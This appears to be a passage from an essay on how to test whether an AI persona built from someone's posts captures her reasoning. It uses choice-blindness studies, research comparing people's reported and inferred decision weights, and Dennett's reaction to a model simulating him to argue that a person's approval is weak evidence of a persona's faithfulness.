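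The same experiments also give evidence that people don't just improvise their views. In the park, participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either at once or when the experimenters questioned them afterwards. They were more likely to notice a reversal at once if their original rating was more extreme. Politically active participants also noticed reversals more often on current issues than on abstract principles. Someone who has argued about housing for years is probably harder to fool about housing than a passer-by. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so their original view apparently still had some influence.

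A more basic reply is that the changed-detail test doesn't depend on people's explanations, only on their reactions to different versions of an event. If the woman opposes every scheme that cuts down old trees and accepts similar schemes that cut down young ones, the age of the trees affects her stance, whatever she says about it. If her opposition instead depends on whether the site is where she usually walks her dog, the test can detect that too, and a persona that only repeats her argument about old trees will fail.

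Morris and colleagues show how to measure such a pattern, using choices about housing of a different kind. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. If $x_k$ is a home's value on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is how much the person cares about it, the standard model gives the home a total value of

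$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k x_k$$

and predicts that the person will usually choose the home with the higher $V$. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices, allowing for people who used shortcuts such as considering only one attribute. They then compared these estimates with the weights that people reported.

The reports were much more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's view would suggest. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the studies of homes. Other participants then saw someone's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about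 how they choose that an observer can't easily infer from their choices. A persona built from posts is in a similar position to the observer, except that the posts also contain the person's own explanations.

These conditions favoured self-knowledge, because the attributes were on the screen and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. About half of those in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when they were excluded. Only 35% to 47% of participants correctly reported their whole method of choosing. People's explanations could be far less accurate in a heated forum argument, where they also want to persuade others and look consistent.

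Researchers could use the method to test personas even if people's explanations of their own reasoning were worthless. They could show the woman pairs of planning schemes that differ in the number of homes, the age of the trees, the rents and the traffic, then estimate from her choices how much weight she gives each factor. They could do the same for her persona and for a persona built from an ally's posts. If her own persona's weights were closer to hers than the other persona's were, her persona would have captured how she weighs homes against trees, which her posts might never state.

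They could also test the objection itself by repeating the exercise with her a few weeks later. If her two sets of weights resembled each other more than they resembled her neighbours', she would have a stable pattern of her own on this issue for a persona to match, even if she couldn't explain it. Otherwise, there would be nothing individual to match. Matching weights still wouldn't mean that the model reaches its answers the way she does, but that doesn't matter for predicting her choices.

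### What a person's approval proves

The person being simulated seems to be the best judge of a persona's reasoning. Dennett told Vice that most answers from the model simulating him were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or clearly got his views wrong, and that he would endorse a few of the best "without further ado".

Dennett's verdict is evidence that the best answers were compatible with his views. But a person can accept many statements that they would never have made. The woman, for example, might accept an argument about traffic even though it is not one of her reasons for being opposed.

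Choice blindness further weakens approval as evidence. Hall and colleagues' participants defended views they had just rejected, because they believed the answers were their own. Telling the woman "this is what you would say" could have a similar effect, especially if the reply uses her favourite phrases. Participants in the HumanLM study were better protected against this because they wrote their own reply before rating the simulated ones.

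Researchers could run a swap control on the simulated person's approval by mixing in unlabelled replies from an ally's persona. To check how carefully she reads, they could also include replies that take her stance for a reason she has rejected in the past.

When a person rejects a reply from a persona based on her posts, that doesn't prove the reply is unfaithful. She might be embarrassed because it states a view she holds but would never post. She might also reject a reply that she would have written when angry but finds too harsh once she is calm.

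A person can even approve of a persona's answer because reading it changed her view. Suppose the persona writes that she would give up the wood if every flat went to a local family at a low rent. She has never considered that trade, but she finds the argument convincing and agrees that it is her view. It may well be her view by then, but her agreement can't show whether it was before she read the answer. To find out, researchers would have to ask her about the trade before showing her the persona's answer.
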